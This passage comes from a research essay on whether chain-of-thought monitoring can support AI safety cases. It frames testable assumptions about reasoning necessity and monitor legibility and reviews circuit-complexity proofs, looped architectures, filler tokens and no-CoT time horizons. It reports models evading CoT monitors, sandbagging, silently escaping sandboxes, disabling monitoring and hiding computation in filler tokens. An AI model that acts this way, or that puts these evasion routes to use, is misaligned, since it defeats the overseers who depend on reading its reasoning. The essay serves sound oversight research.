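The evasion rate, *ε*, is the share of *successful* harmful runs that the monitor fails to flag. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage 100 times and succeeds 10 times. The monitor flags all 90 failures but only 5 of the successes. It has missed 5% of all attempts but 50% of the successful ones, so *ε* is 50%. A developer who doesn't specify the denominator can report 5% instead.

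### The budget and the expiry date

Naor limits the adversary's computing time. The corresponding limit here is the elicitation budget, *B*, which covers the access, effort, computing and training that testers may use to bring out the model's best performance.

Small differences in *B* can reverse a result. OpenAI asked Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and measured how often a monitor could tell from the CoT. Adding a sentence that told Astra its reasoning was monitored made little difference. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. When Sol was given the same instruction, the monitor still caught nearly 100%.

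An assumption with no budget would be too easy to pass, but too large a budget can make it too hard. Schulz reviews experiments in which researchers gave models more and more help against a monitor, from information about the monitoring to reinforcement learning. With enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded the monitor completely, so an assumption with an unlimited *B* would be false for those models.

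For models in wide use, Schulz proposes giving testers every resource that fits in a prompt, since a deployed model could come across the same information. For training, the budget should reflect how much pressure there was on the model to hide its reasoning during development. Schulz considers comparing the two an open problem.

The last parameter is an expiry date. Developers update their models and monitors, testers find better methods, and published research on monitoring can end up in the next model's training data. Without an expiry date, a developer could keep citing a test of a system it has since replaced.

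### A filled-in example

Let *D* be the task distribution, with every task at or above difficulty *h*, and let *A* be any version of the named agent that testers can produce within budget *B*. The necessity clause is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[A \text{ completes } x \text{ without a CoT}] \le s.$$

The legibility clause is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M \text{ does not flag the run} \mid A \text{ completes } x \text{ using its CoT}] \le \varepsilon,$$

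where *M* flags at most a share *φ* of harmless runs. Both must hold for every such *A* until the expiry date.

The example below concerns a company that uses a coding agent to work on its own software. The values are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Parameter | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Model and architecture | One trained version of the coding agent, with an ordinary text CoT and text-only memory |
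| Task distribution | Sabotage projects hidden in ordinary coding work, drawn at random from a collection fixed in advance |
| Difficulty threshold, *h* | 8 hours of work for a skilled engineer |
| Highest tolerated success without a CoT, *s* | 10% |
| Monitor, *M* | One fixed version of a model that reads the CoT, commands and results |
| False positive rate, *φ* | 1% of the company's ordinary coding runs |
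| Evasion rate, *ε* | 1% |
| Elicitation budget, *B* | Any prompt, plus fine-tuning (further training) with up to 1% of the computing used for the agent's reinforcement learning |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test, or any change to the agent or monitor if that comes sooner |

For the coverage clause, which has no formula, the company would list the harms it is worried about, such as the agent copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. It would then claim that the agent can't cause any of them without completing a sabotage project of at least eight hours.

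By contrast, no result could refute the claim that "sufficiently sophisticated sabotage always leaves traces that an appropriate monitor could find". A defender could dismiss any silent sabotage as not sophisticated enough, and any monitor that missed something as not appropriate.

The assumption "No coding agent can do anything harmful without first writing readable reasoning" is precise enough to test, but OpenAI's honeypot runs without a CoT already refute it. Because it covers every agent and every harmful act, however easy, refuting it doesn't show whether a particular agent could complete an eight-hour project without writing readable reasoning.

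### How someone could refute each clause

Naor devised his classes for cryptography, so applying them to these clauses is an extrapolation.

Necessity is at best somewhat falsifiable, the class in which the verifier has to run the falsifier's program. Suppose the company published one of its eight-hour projects as a challenge. A finished project would show that someone had completed it, but not that the agent had done so without a CoT. In a factoring challenge, the verifier only needs to check that the two prime factors are correct, however the falsifier found them. To disprove necessity, the falsifier would have to submit a prompt or a fine-tuned version of the agent. The verifier would then run it on new tasks and check that it wrote no reasoning.

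The tasks must be new because an agent can succeed without a CoT by remembering a solution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra on mathematics problems without a CoT, warned that earlier exposure to the problems might have inflated Astra's results. The verifier may, however, need fewer runs than a cryptographer would. A few hundred runs can give a clear answer when *s* is 10%, whereas Naor's verifier may need about 1/*ε* runs for a very small *ε*.

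Legibility is much harder to refute if the assumption doesn't specify the monitor. The claim is then that, for every successful run, *some* reader could work out from the CoT what the model was doing. This has the same structure as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, with a reader in place of the extractor. A falsifier who produced a baffling CoT would have to show that no reader anyone might build could understand it.

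Theoretical measures of silent reasoning also depend on which parts of a computation count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user because no precise definition exists. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter for a model that produces text by revising a whole block over several steps. The model's opaque serial depth is at most about 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate versions count as readable, but can be up to 28.6 times as high if they don't.

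Naming the monitor in advance moves legibility into the somewhat falsifiable class. The verifier runs the falsifier's version of the agent on harmful tasks, runs the agent on harmless ones, and counts the runs that the monitor flags. It must also hide from the monitor which runs are harmful, much as it must keep a secret in Naor's challenge for pseudorandom generators. For this reason, OpenAI removed the secret instructions from the record before showing it to the monitor. If the company improves its monitor after a failure, it has made a new assumption that needs its own test.

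Coverage doesn't fit any of Naor's classes because it is a claim about the world. Testing it takes threat modelling, which means listing the ways a harm could happen and working out what each would require of the agent. A single easy route to the harm would refute the clause, and sometimes a security team could demonstrate one safely in a copy of the company's systems. But no search can establish that the list is complete. Naor himself ran into the limits of his scheme outside mathematics, where he wanted falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and the abilities of human users but left open whether that was possible.

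### Is this just another way to say that monitoring works?

Bob asked Alice whether her assumption was any weaker than the claim that her scheme was secure. The equivalent question here is whether the three clauses are weaker than the claim that our monitoring works.

Necessity is clearly independent of the monitor, since it doesn't mention the monitor and someone with no interest in monitoring could test it. Coverage is also independent. Legibility is more doubtful, because "our monitor flags 99% of successful sabotage" is very close to the conclusion the company wants to reach. It is narrower than that conclusion, since it covers only one class of tasks, a limited budget and runs in which the agent relies on its CoT. The company could make it more independent by using tasks like OpenAI's hidden mathematics problems, which test whether an agent can conceal necessary reasoning but don't involve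 sabotage. The company would then need evidence that the result carries over to sabotage.

Cryptographers accept some assumptions of this sort. Naor observes that common block ciphers don't seem to rest on any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". The legibility assumption is similar, but it hasn't faced decades of public attempts to break it, as those ciphers have.

If a clause is refuted, the company loses its argument for why monitoring should work, but the monitoring might still be effective. For example, Astra's silent attacks on the honeypot refute necessity for that task, but a monitor that read the full record caught every successful attack.

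### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

Factoring is the same problem today as it was in 1977, so every failed attempt since then is evidence that it is hard. But a developer can replace a trained model within months, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

AISI measured the no-CoT time horizons of Sol and Astra on competition mathematics, meaning the time humans need for problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even allowing for some error in AISI's figures, a modest limit on depth evidently doesn't guarantee a modest limit on what a model can do without written reasoning.

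A more serious difference from factoring is that the model under test may be the adversary, and it may be able to pretend that it needs a CoT. Such deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Successes without a CoT are therefore more informative about necessity than failures. If the agent completes an unfamiliar eight-hour project without a CoT, it didn't need one for that project. If it fails, it may have needed a CoT or may have been sandbagging.

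Legibility tests have a related problem, which is that a good result from an agent with no reason to hide anything could overstate how well the monitor would do against an agent that had one. In a coding test, OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning either more or less revealing to a monitor. Astra could make its cheating harder to detect, but apparently not easier.

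## Choosing the class of tasks

For most tasks, the only evidence that a model needs a CoT is that testers failed to get it to succeed without one. For a few artificial tasks, theorists can prove that no transformer succeeds without a CoT once the input is long enough. These tasks look nothing like sabotage, but the proofs show which properties of a task make written reasoning necessary.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

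The proofs treat a neural network as a circuit made of simple components called gates. Each gate takes some bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, on its way to the output.

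A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length *n*. The class TC⁰ contains the families built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose size grows no faster than some power of *n* and whose depth doesn't grow. Each gate may read any number of inputs. These circuits, which He and colleagues call shallow, can add up *n* numbers, multiply, divide and sort because majority gates can count.

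A forward pass fits this description. In each layer, the model takes weighted averages over the earlier tokens and does some further arithmetic on the result. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can compute the whole pass if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, since there are more tokens to average over, but the number of layers stays the same. Running the model any fixed number of times still gives a constant depth. With a CoT, the number of passes can grow with the input, so the depth can too.

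### The ceiling of a task

For He and colleagues, a task consists of a correct answer *y*(*x*) for every input *x* and a distribution *D*ₙ over inputs of length *n*. The ceiling of the task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d, m) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,m)} \Pr_{x \sim D_n}[C(x) = y(x)].$$

$\mathcal{C}_n(d,m)$ is the set of circuits with depth at most *d* and at most *n*ᵐ gates. The circuits may use random bits, in which case the probability is also taken over those bits. The definition has to fix *d* and *m* in advance because, for any single input length, a big enough circuit could store the answer to every input.

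Let *b* be the accuracy of guessing. There are three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if, for some constant *γ* > 0, the ceiling is at most 1 − *γ* on all sufficiently long inputs.
- It is maximally serial if, as inputs get longer, the ceiling falls to *b* plus an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n*.

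Testers need at least the average-case kind, since a shallow circuit may solve nearly every instance of a task that is only inherently serial.

### A worked example with five cards

The die rotations from the previous section combine in the same way as certain shuffles of five cards, which are easier to follow by hand. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Sixty of them are even, meaning they take an even number of swaps, and mathematicians call this set A₅. In the word problem of A₅, the input is a list of *n* shuffles, each drawn at random from the 60. The answer is the single shuffle that has the same effect as the whole list.

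Take two of the 60. Shuffle R moves the card in position 1 to position 2, the card in 2 to 3, and the card in 3 to 1. Shuffle S does the same with positions 3, 4 and 5. Here are two lists of four shuffles, applied to the cards ABCDE:

| Shuffles applied | R, S, R, S | R, R, S, S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| 1 | CABDE | CABDE |
| 2 | CAEBD | BCADE |
| 3 | ECABD | BCEAD |
| 4 | ECDAB | BCDEA |

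Both lists contain two Rs and two Ss, but the cards end up in different orders. A circuit therefore can't find the answer by counting how often each shuffle occurs. Order doesn't matter for a dial with 60 positions, where each step turns the dial by some amount, so a shallow circuit can add up the turns and always be right. Both tasks have 60 possible answers, but the ceiling on a shallow circuit's accuracy is 100% for the dial and close to 1 in 60, or 1.7%, for the cards.

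If the task used all 120 shuffles, a circuit could compute whether the overall result is odd or even by counting the odd shuffles in the list. This would rule out half the answers and double its chance of guessing right. Using only the even shuffles removes this shortcut, because the result is then always even.

To prove the 1.7% ceiling, He and colleagues use a reduction much like a cryptographer's. Suppose a shallow circuit does slightly better than guessing on random lists, and we want to use it on one particular list *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ. Choose random shuffles *h*₀, …, *h*ₙ and replace each *g*ᵢ with

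$$\tilde{g}_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

When we multiply the new list, each *h* in the middle cancels with its inverse, leaving *h*₀⁻¹(*g*₁⋯*g*ₙ)*h*ₙ. The new list is completely random, so the circuit has its usual small advantage on it. Undoing *h*₀ and *h*ₙ turns the circuit's output into an estimate of the original answer. Comparing many such estimates, made in parallel, gives the right answer for every possible list. So a small advantage on random lists would give a shallow circuit that solves the whole problem.

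### The proof rests on a hardness assumption

Nobody has proved that such a circuit is impossible. The word problem of A₅ belongs to NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. A circuit can solve it within that depth by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A shallow circuit for the problem exists only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but He and colleagues listed the question as open in September 2026.

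The claim that models need a CoT for the card task therefore itself depends on a hardness assumption. The assumption is a good one by Goldwasser and Kalai's standard, because it has nothing to do with language models. It does less well by Naor's standard, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit, so no solved instance of any particular length could refute it. To refute it, someone would have to construct a family of circuits and prove that it works.

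The parity task, which is to say whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones, gives a version that needs no conjecture. If a model stores each value with a constant number of bits, however long the input, a forward pass falls into AC⁰, a weaker class without majority gates. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ circuits do barely better than chance at parity. But TC⁰ circuits can count, so they solve it easily. The result therefore depends entirely on how we model the network's numerical precision, which makes parity a poor basis for a safety claim even though its proof is firmer.

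### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems that hold for every transformer, however it was trained. The theorems don't depend on the conjecture; only the 1.7% figure for the card task does. Let acc(*π*) be the accuracy of model *π* with its CoT. Let acc(*π*ᶲ) be its accuracy after someone replaces the finished CoT with text that doesn't depend on that CoT, such as filler or a copy of the question.

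The Necessity theorem is

$$\text{acc}(\pi^{\Phi}) \le \text{ceiling}_n.$$

The replacement text contains none of the model's work, so the model computes the answer in a constant number of steps, which a shallow circuit could also do. On long card lists, every transformer falls to 1.7%. Training can't remove the need for a CoT, though it can improve what the model writes there.

The Depth theorem is about imitating the CoT. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write CoTs like the model's, and let *η* measure how far it is from succeeding. If *η* is 0, it produces every possible CoT exactly as often as the model does, and if *η* is 1, the two never produce the same one. Then

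$$\text{acc}(\pi) - \text{ceiling}_n \le \eta.$$

For a model that gets 90% of long card lists right, *η* must be at least 0.88. The steps in its CoT have to build on one another, so no training method can keep them compressed into a few tokens as the lists get longer.

The Locality theorem is

$$\text{acc}(\pi) \le \text{dec}(\pi),$$

where dec(*π*) is the best accuracy of a shallow circuit that reads the input and the finished CoT. The model gives its answer in one more forward pass, so all the serial work must already be in the text. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a reader who knows how the model writes can get the answer without redoing the work. This doesn't help with a CoT in a private code, though.

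All three theorems assume a short answer. If the answer grows with the input, the model can do serial work while writing it, and the answer's tokens then count as part of the chain. A coding agent's commands and code can likewise carry results from one step to the next, so the theorems don't show that an agent with no CoT would fail at a long project.

### What happens when researchers erase the CoT

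Small transformers trained by He and colleagues solved lists of up to 128 shuffles by writing down the running result, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer didn't change this. On lists of 32 shuffles, models trained this way scored 71% to 80% with their CoT and at most 1.9% without it.

Other small models learned the task without a CoT, helped during training by the correct running result at every position. A model with two layers could follow about the first 8 shuffles, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. A test with 64 shuffles would therefore have shown that a CoT was necessary for the two-layer model and mostly unnecessary for the eight-layer one.

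The theorems stop being useful for real models at practical list lengths. Pairing neighbours takes only ten rounds for a list of 1,024 shuffles, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorems therefore don't rule out a large model that learned in training to solve every list of practical length in one pass.

Current open-weight models are nowhere near that. The researchers described the card task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With a CoT, the largest model solved 62% of lists with four shuffles and 29% with eight. Without a CoT, no model got above 3%. But the models did just as badly without a CoT on the dial task, which a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, and four steps are far too few to exhaust dozens of layers. The results therefore don't confirm the theory. The models evidently hadn't learned to do either task without a CoT, which reflects their training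 rather than the limits of transformers.

The small models had a similar problem on another task. Its ceiling was 100%, but they reached only 25% without a CoT on the longest lists because training didn't produce the circuit that would have solved it. So even an honest model's failure without a CoT doesn't prove that the task requires one, since a later version may learn such a circuit.

Nobody knows the upper limit on the ordinary mathematics a model can do without a CoT, so no theory predicts the 52 to 82 points that four open-weight models lost when they worked without one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the four models still solved 13% to 33% without a CoT, and the largest model solved the most. These results don't limit what a later model could do without a CoT, because they measure only those four models.

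Shuffling the sentences of the CoT changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. This fits the Locality theorem, since in one pass a model can easily find a sentence that states the answer but can't easily put thousands of tokens back in order.

It isn't clear what a ceiling would mean for dangerous tasks, because the definition requires one correct answer for each input and a sabotage project may have many successful outcomes. Even ordinary benchmarks are hard to classify. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* labelled five of them by the basic computational problem each one resembled, then used a language model to label individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.29, well short of the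 target of 0.7. A rougher division between mathematics and knowledge worked better, since writing a CoT added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and less than 5 on the two that mostly test knowledge.

### Recurrent depth

So far the number of layers has been fixed. In a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, some or all of the layers run several times before the model outputs a token. If *L*_fixed layers run once and *L*_loop layers run *T* times, the effective depth is

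$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \cdot L_{\text{loop}}.$$

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Repeating layers lets developers deepen the computation without storing more weights.

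If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is still constant and all three theorems still hold, but the number of loops affects the length at which they start to matter. In the card experiments, going from two layers to eight raised the number of shuffles a model could follow from 8 to 110. Loops may not help as much, because those layers each had their own weights. Even so, a task that requires a CoT at two loops may well not require one at four.

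In some designs, the model computes how many loops each token gets. The Universal Transformer of 2018 computes a stopping probability for each token after each loop, and stops looping on a token once its probabilities add up to a threshold. It also caps the number of loops, so its depth is bounded by a constant.

Without a maximum number of loops, the number could grow with the input, and the argument for necessity would fail. The model could do one round of pairing per loop and solve card lists of any length without writing any text. He and colleagues show that their theorems still apply, but to the sequence of internal states. The serial work is still necessary, but it no longer has to pass through text. Passing internal states from token to token has the same effect. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* counts large models that do this as especially concerning.

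Public information doesn't settle which design OpenAI's Astra has. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes only part of the network as looped. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI's chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) treats this statement as an answer to the worst fears. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but points out that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

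The system card doesn't resolve this, because its section on data and training omits the architecture. In its discussion of monitorability, OpenAI mentions architecture only to say that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra can control its CoT better than earlier models. An outside tester therefore can't fill in the architecture row of the assumption for Astra. OpenAI could fill it in by stating the maximum number of loops per token and whether any internal state passes between tokens.

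Researchers have begun to test whether loops make a CoT less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested two small Ouro models with 4, 6 and 8 loops. Each question came with a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and in some tests the prompt told the model to hide the cue's influence. A monitor judged from the CoT whether the model had used the cue. The score compares how often the monitor detected this use with a lower bound on the share of correct answers caused by the cue.

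When the prompt asked for concealment, increasing the number of loops from 4 to 8 lowered the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not drop consistently on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the models in those comparisons also differed in training.

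The drops don't bear directly on whether chain of thought is necessary, because repeating an answer the user has already supplied takes no serial reasoning. They show what the models leave out when asked, not what they can do without writing out their reasoning. The Ouro models use 4 loops by default, and a model trained to use 8 might behave differently.

### Necessity depends on the model as well as the task

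In a further account of the hint experiments with eleven models, Dhoot breaks the results down by type of puzzle. Without a CoT, almost every model could solve simple elimination puzzles such as "it is not A; its position (A=1st) is odd", which leaves C when there are four options. Two of the open-weight models, OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, relied heavily on a CoT for the same puzzles. Nearly all the models could solve nearly everything with a CoT, so the differences came from what each could solve without one.

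Dhoot also made three levels of difficulty for each type of puzzle, but the levels mattered little. A model that couldn't silently multiply a five-digit number by a four-digit one usually couldn't multiply two three-digit numbers either. Making a task harder for people, or adding a few more steps, may therefore not make a CoT more necessary. Dhoot concludes that a safety case based on CoT monitoring can only be about a specific model.

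*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found an even sharper contrast on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A CoT raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points and lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 29. Without a CoT, both models could still write up to 256 tokens of code, so they may have done some intermediate work in the code itself.

A proof that a task is serial therefore can't replace a measurement on the model being tested, but it can help testers choose tasks on which the result is likely to hold for more than one model release.

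### Rules for choosing tasks

Testers should look for a long series of steps that each depend on the last, and then try to find a shortcut that skips the steps. One of Dhoot's puzzles starts with 3 and repeats a rule three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. This gives 70, then 5, then 42. Multiplying by 69, adding 29, and taking the remainder once gives the same result as three rounds of the rule, for any starting number. Since anyone can work out this combined rule without knowing the starting number, the steps depend on one another less than they seem to.

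Shortcuts are harder to spot in realistic tasks, but measurements can reveal them. Testers can increase the number of dependent steps while keeping the question and answer about the same length. If the task is serial for that model, its success rate should fall much more without a CoT than with one as the steps increase. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found this pattern in its benchmarks. Testers should also include a control task in the same format with a known shortcut, like the dial. If the model fails equally on both, it may just be bad at the format.

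The model also mustn't be able to answer from memory. This is easy to ensure for the card task, since there are more than 10²⁸ lists of 16 shuffles and a program can easily generate new ones. Software projects take people days to write and often resemble public code. Testers can keep the projects private and change details so that a remembered solution no longer works, but they can rarely be certain that the model isn't relying on memory. The models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* scored as high as 95% on a set of science questions without a CoT, perhaps partly because they had seen the questions in training.

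A long task doesn't necessarily require a CoT if it splits into short ones. Suppose an eight-hour project consists of 20 pieces, and a model completes each one without a CoT 95% of the time. If failures are independent, it completes the whole project 36% of the time, far above the 10% limit in the earlier example. The agent doesn't need a CoT to connect the pieces, because its files and command output already record what it has done. Testers should therefore judge a task by the longest stretch of dependent reasoning that no permitted action interrupts, rather than by total working time. They should also test the pieces separately without a CoT.

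These properties conflict with the last requirement, which is that the tasks resemble the harm. The hidden mathematics problems that OpenAI used to test Astra are likely to need a CoT, because OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, but secretly doing mathematics is not the harm that people worry about. OpenAI's sabotage tests are much closer to the real concern, but OpenAI didn't select them for needing a CoT. In these tests, the agent starts from a partial record of an employee's coding session and is asked to do things like disable monitoring or transfer protected weights, inside an isolated copy of the relevant services.

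A company could use both kinds of task and try to connect them by working out what reasoning a real sabotage project would require. For example, if a project requires tracing how a change spreads through a large codebase, testers can build new tracing problems of the same length and measure whether the agent can solve them without writing out its reasoning. If it can, the project is probably a bad choice for the necessity clause, even if it would take a person many hours.

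Doing two tasks at once may add difficulty beyond that of each task alone. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some hidden mathematics problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Testing the reasoning in isolation could therefore understate how much a covert agent needs to write.

### Harms that need little reasoning

A company's security staff can test the coverage clause by looking for the route to each listed harm that takes the fewest dependent steps. They then run the agent on that route in a copy of the company's systems, without a CoT and with any instructions it could plausibly come across. If its success rate exceeds *s*, necessity gives no protection against that harm.

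Some of OpenAI's tests suggest that this list would be uncomfortably long. In one, Astra had to get around the restrictions of a sandbox (a confined environment for running code) and disable a test monitor outside it while doing one of 40 ordinary coding tasks. It sometimes succeeded without step-by-step instructions and without alerting a monitor that read only the CoT, mostly when it was set to reason little. In the sabotage tests, too, Astra evaded the CoT-only monitor more often at low reasoning settings. These runs show that Astra could complete the harmful part without writing enough for the monitor to catch it, but they could include some CoT, so they don't prove that it needed none.

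This matters less when the action itself is conspicuous. OpenAI expects that a monitor that sees only actions would flag many highly destructive acts, and the monitor that read the full record caught every sandbox escape. A company could reasonably exclude such harms from the CoT argument and rely on monitoring actions and restricting access.

Choosing harder tasks doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging. A model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question needs almost no reasoning to pick a wrong one, and the result looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI gives deliberately poor work on safety research as another case where actions alone may not reveal intent. If the model can underperform without writing about it, a monitor may find nothing in either its CoT or its actions. A company that includes sandbagging on its list of harms therefore needs a separate argument, perhaps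 based on the model's internal activity, which OpenAI is investigating as an alternative to reading the CoT.

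## Setting the difficulty threshold

The example assumption used placeholder figures. It set the difficulty threshold *h* at eight hours of skilled work and allowed the agent to succeed without a CoT at most 10% of the time. To justify real figures, a company needs to know how quickly its agent's success rate without a CoT falls as tasks get longer, and at what length it drops below 10%. Researchers have mostly measured this on tasks that take people minutes or less, so any figure for an eight-hour project is an extrapolation.

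### Measuring ability without a CoT

In Schulz's terms, testers overshoot a model's true ability without a CoT if they leave it somewhere to reason, and undershoot it if they fail to elicit the model's best performance.

Overshooting is fairly easy to prevent in mathematics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to reply immediately with just a number and showed them ten example problems answered that way. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to write its answer next. Testers can check for hidden reasoning afterwards if the provider reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. In one batch of 71,000 responses from GPT-6 Astra, the count was always zero.

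A high score can also come from memory. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of them without a CoT and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on harder problems. Greenblatt's replacement set has 907 problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones, and Opus 4.5's success rate on it falls with difficulty.

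### Filler tokens

Undershooting is harder to rule out, partly because of filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler can help because a transformer does some computation at every position and can draw on all of it when it answers. But filler doesn't let the model do a longer series of dependent steps.

Pfau and colleagues (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two early language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly, but warned against assuming that this would hold for larger models. It did not hold for Opus 4.5, whose score on the competition set rose from 45% to 51% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Stating the problem five times worked equally well. Among models that could benefit, repetition lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

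The best filler depends on the model and the task. On arithmetic, Greenblatt's counting tokens cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while stating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. But on questions that require chaining three facts, counting tokens raised the same model's score from 18% to 34%, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three artificial tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler. They also tried to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to use filler, but it gained no benefit that lasted into testing. Testers therefore can't count on fine-tuning to find these gains and have to try several kinds and lengths of filler on each type of task.

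GPT-6 Astra gained more than Opus 4.5 did. On competition mathematics, 500 counting tokens raised its score from 77% to about 89%. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

A monitor that reads text can't see any of this computation. Baherwani and colleagues showed that filler let Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without becoming less accurate at its visible task. A developer with access to the model's internal state may be able to see more. *Reading Between the Dots* describes a method that recovered intermediate results from two open-weight models with 80% to 95% accuracy. But the monitor in the example assumption reads only the CoT, commands and results, so for that assumption, anything a model can do with filler has to count as something it can do without a CoT.

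### Fitting a time horizon

The most direct way to compare models is to estimate the task length at which each succeeds half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) does this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its test suite, Think Fast, has 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as reasoning about scheming. The required responses range from a single token to longer answers or several rounds of action. For each benchmark, the researchers used prompts and output-format restrictions to stop the model from reasoning before it answered.

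They measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the average time a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for an estimate.

The second measure of difficulty is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts at each question. The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini never solved. They say the models they tested rarely solved such questions without a CoT, but this may not be true of a much stronger model.

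For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If *t* is the human working time, the predicted success rate is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}.$$

*H* is the 50% horizon, because the success rate is one half when *t* = *H*. The slope *β* determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, with a horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 1, the model would succeed on 10% of tasks that take 27 minutes. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs.

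| | Human working time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Time for the horizon to double | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167–691 days | 341–571 days |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, or left out any one model. It ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas. GPT-5.5's horizon is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under a minute to 62 minutes.

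With a CoT, the horizon on software tasks had been doubling about twice as fast, every 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say produced most of the progress since GPT-4. This supported the necessity clause, because it meant that models increasingly depended on a CoT for the longest tasks they could do.

Ward and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without readable reasoning, because reasoning models may underperform when forced into an unfamiliar format. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether it is being tested, but probably not enough to plan a long campaign for power. They say their results show how much a model could keep out of its CoT, but don't show that any current model is hiding its reasoning.

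### What the difficulty scales miss

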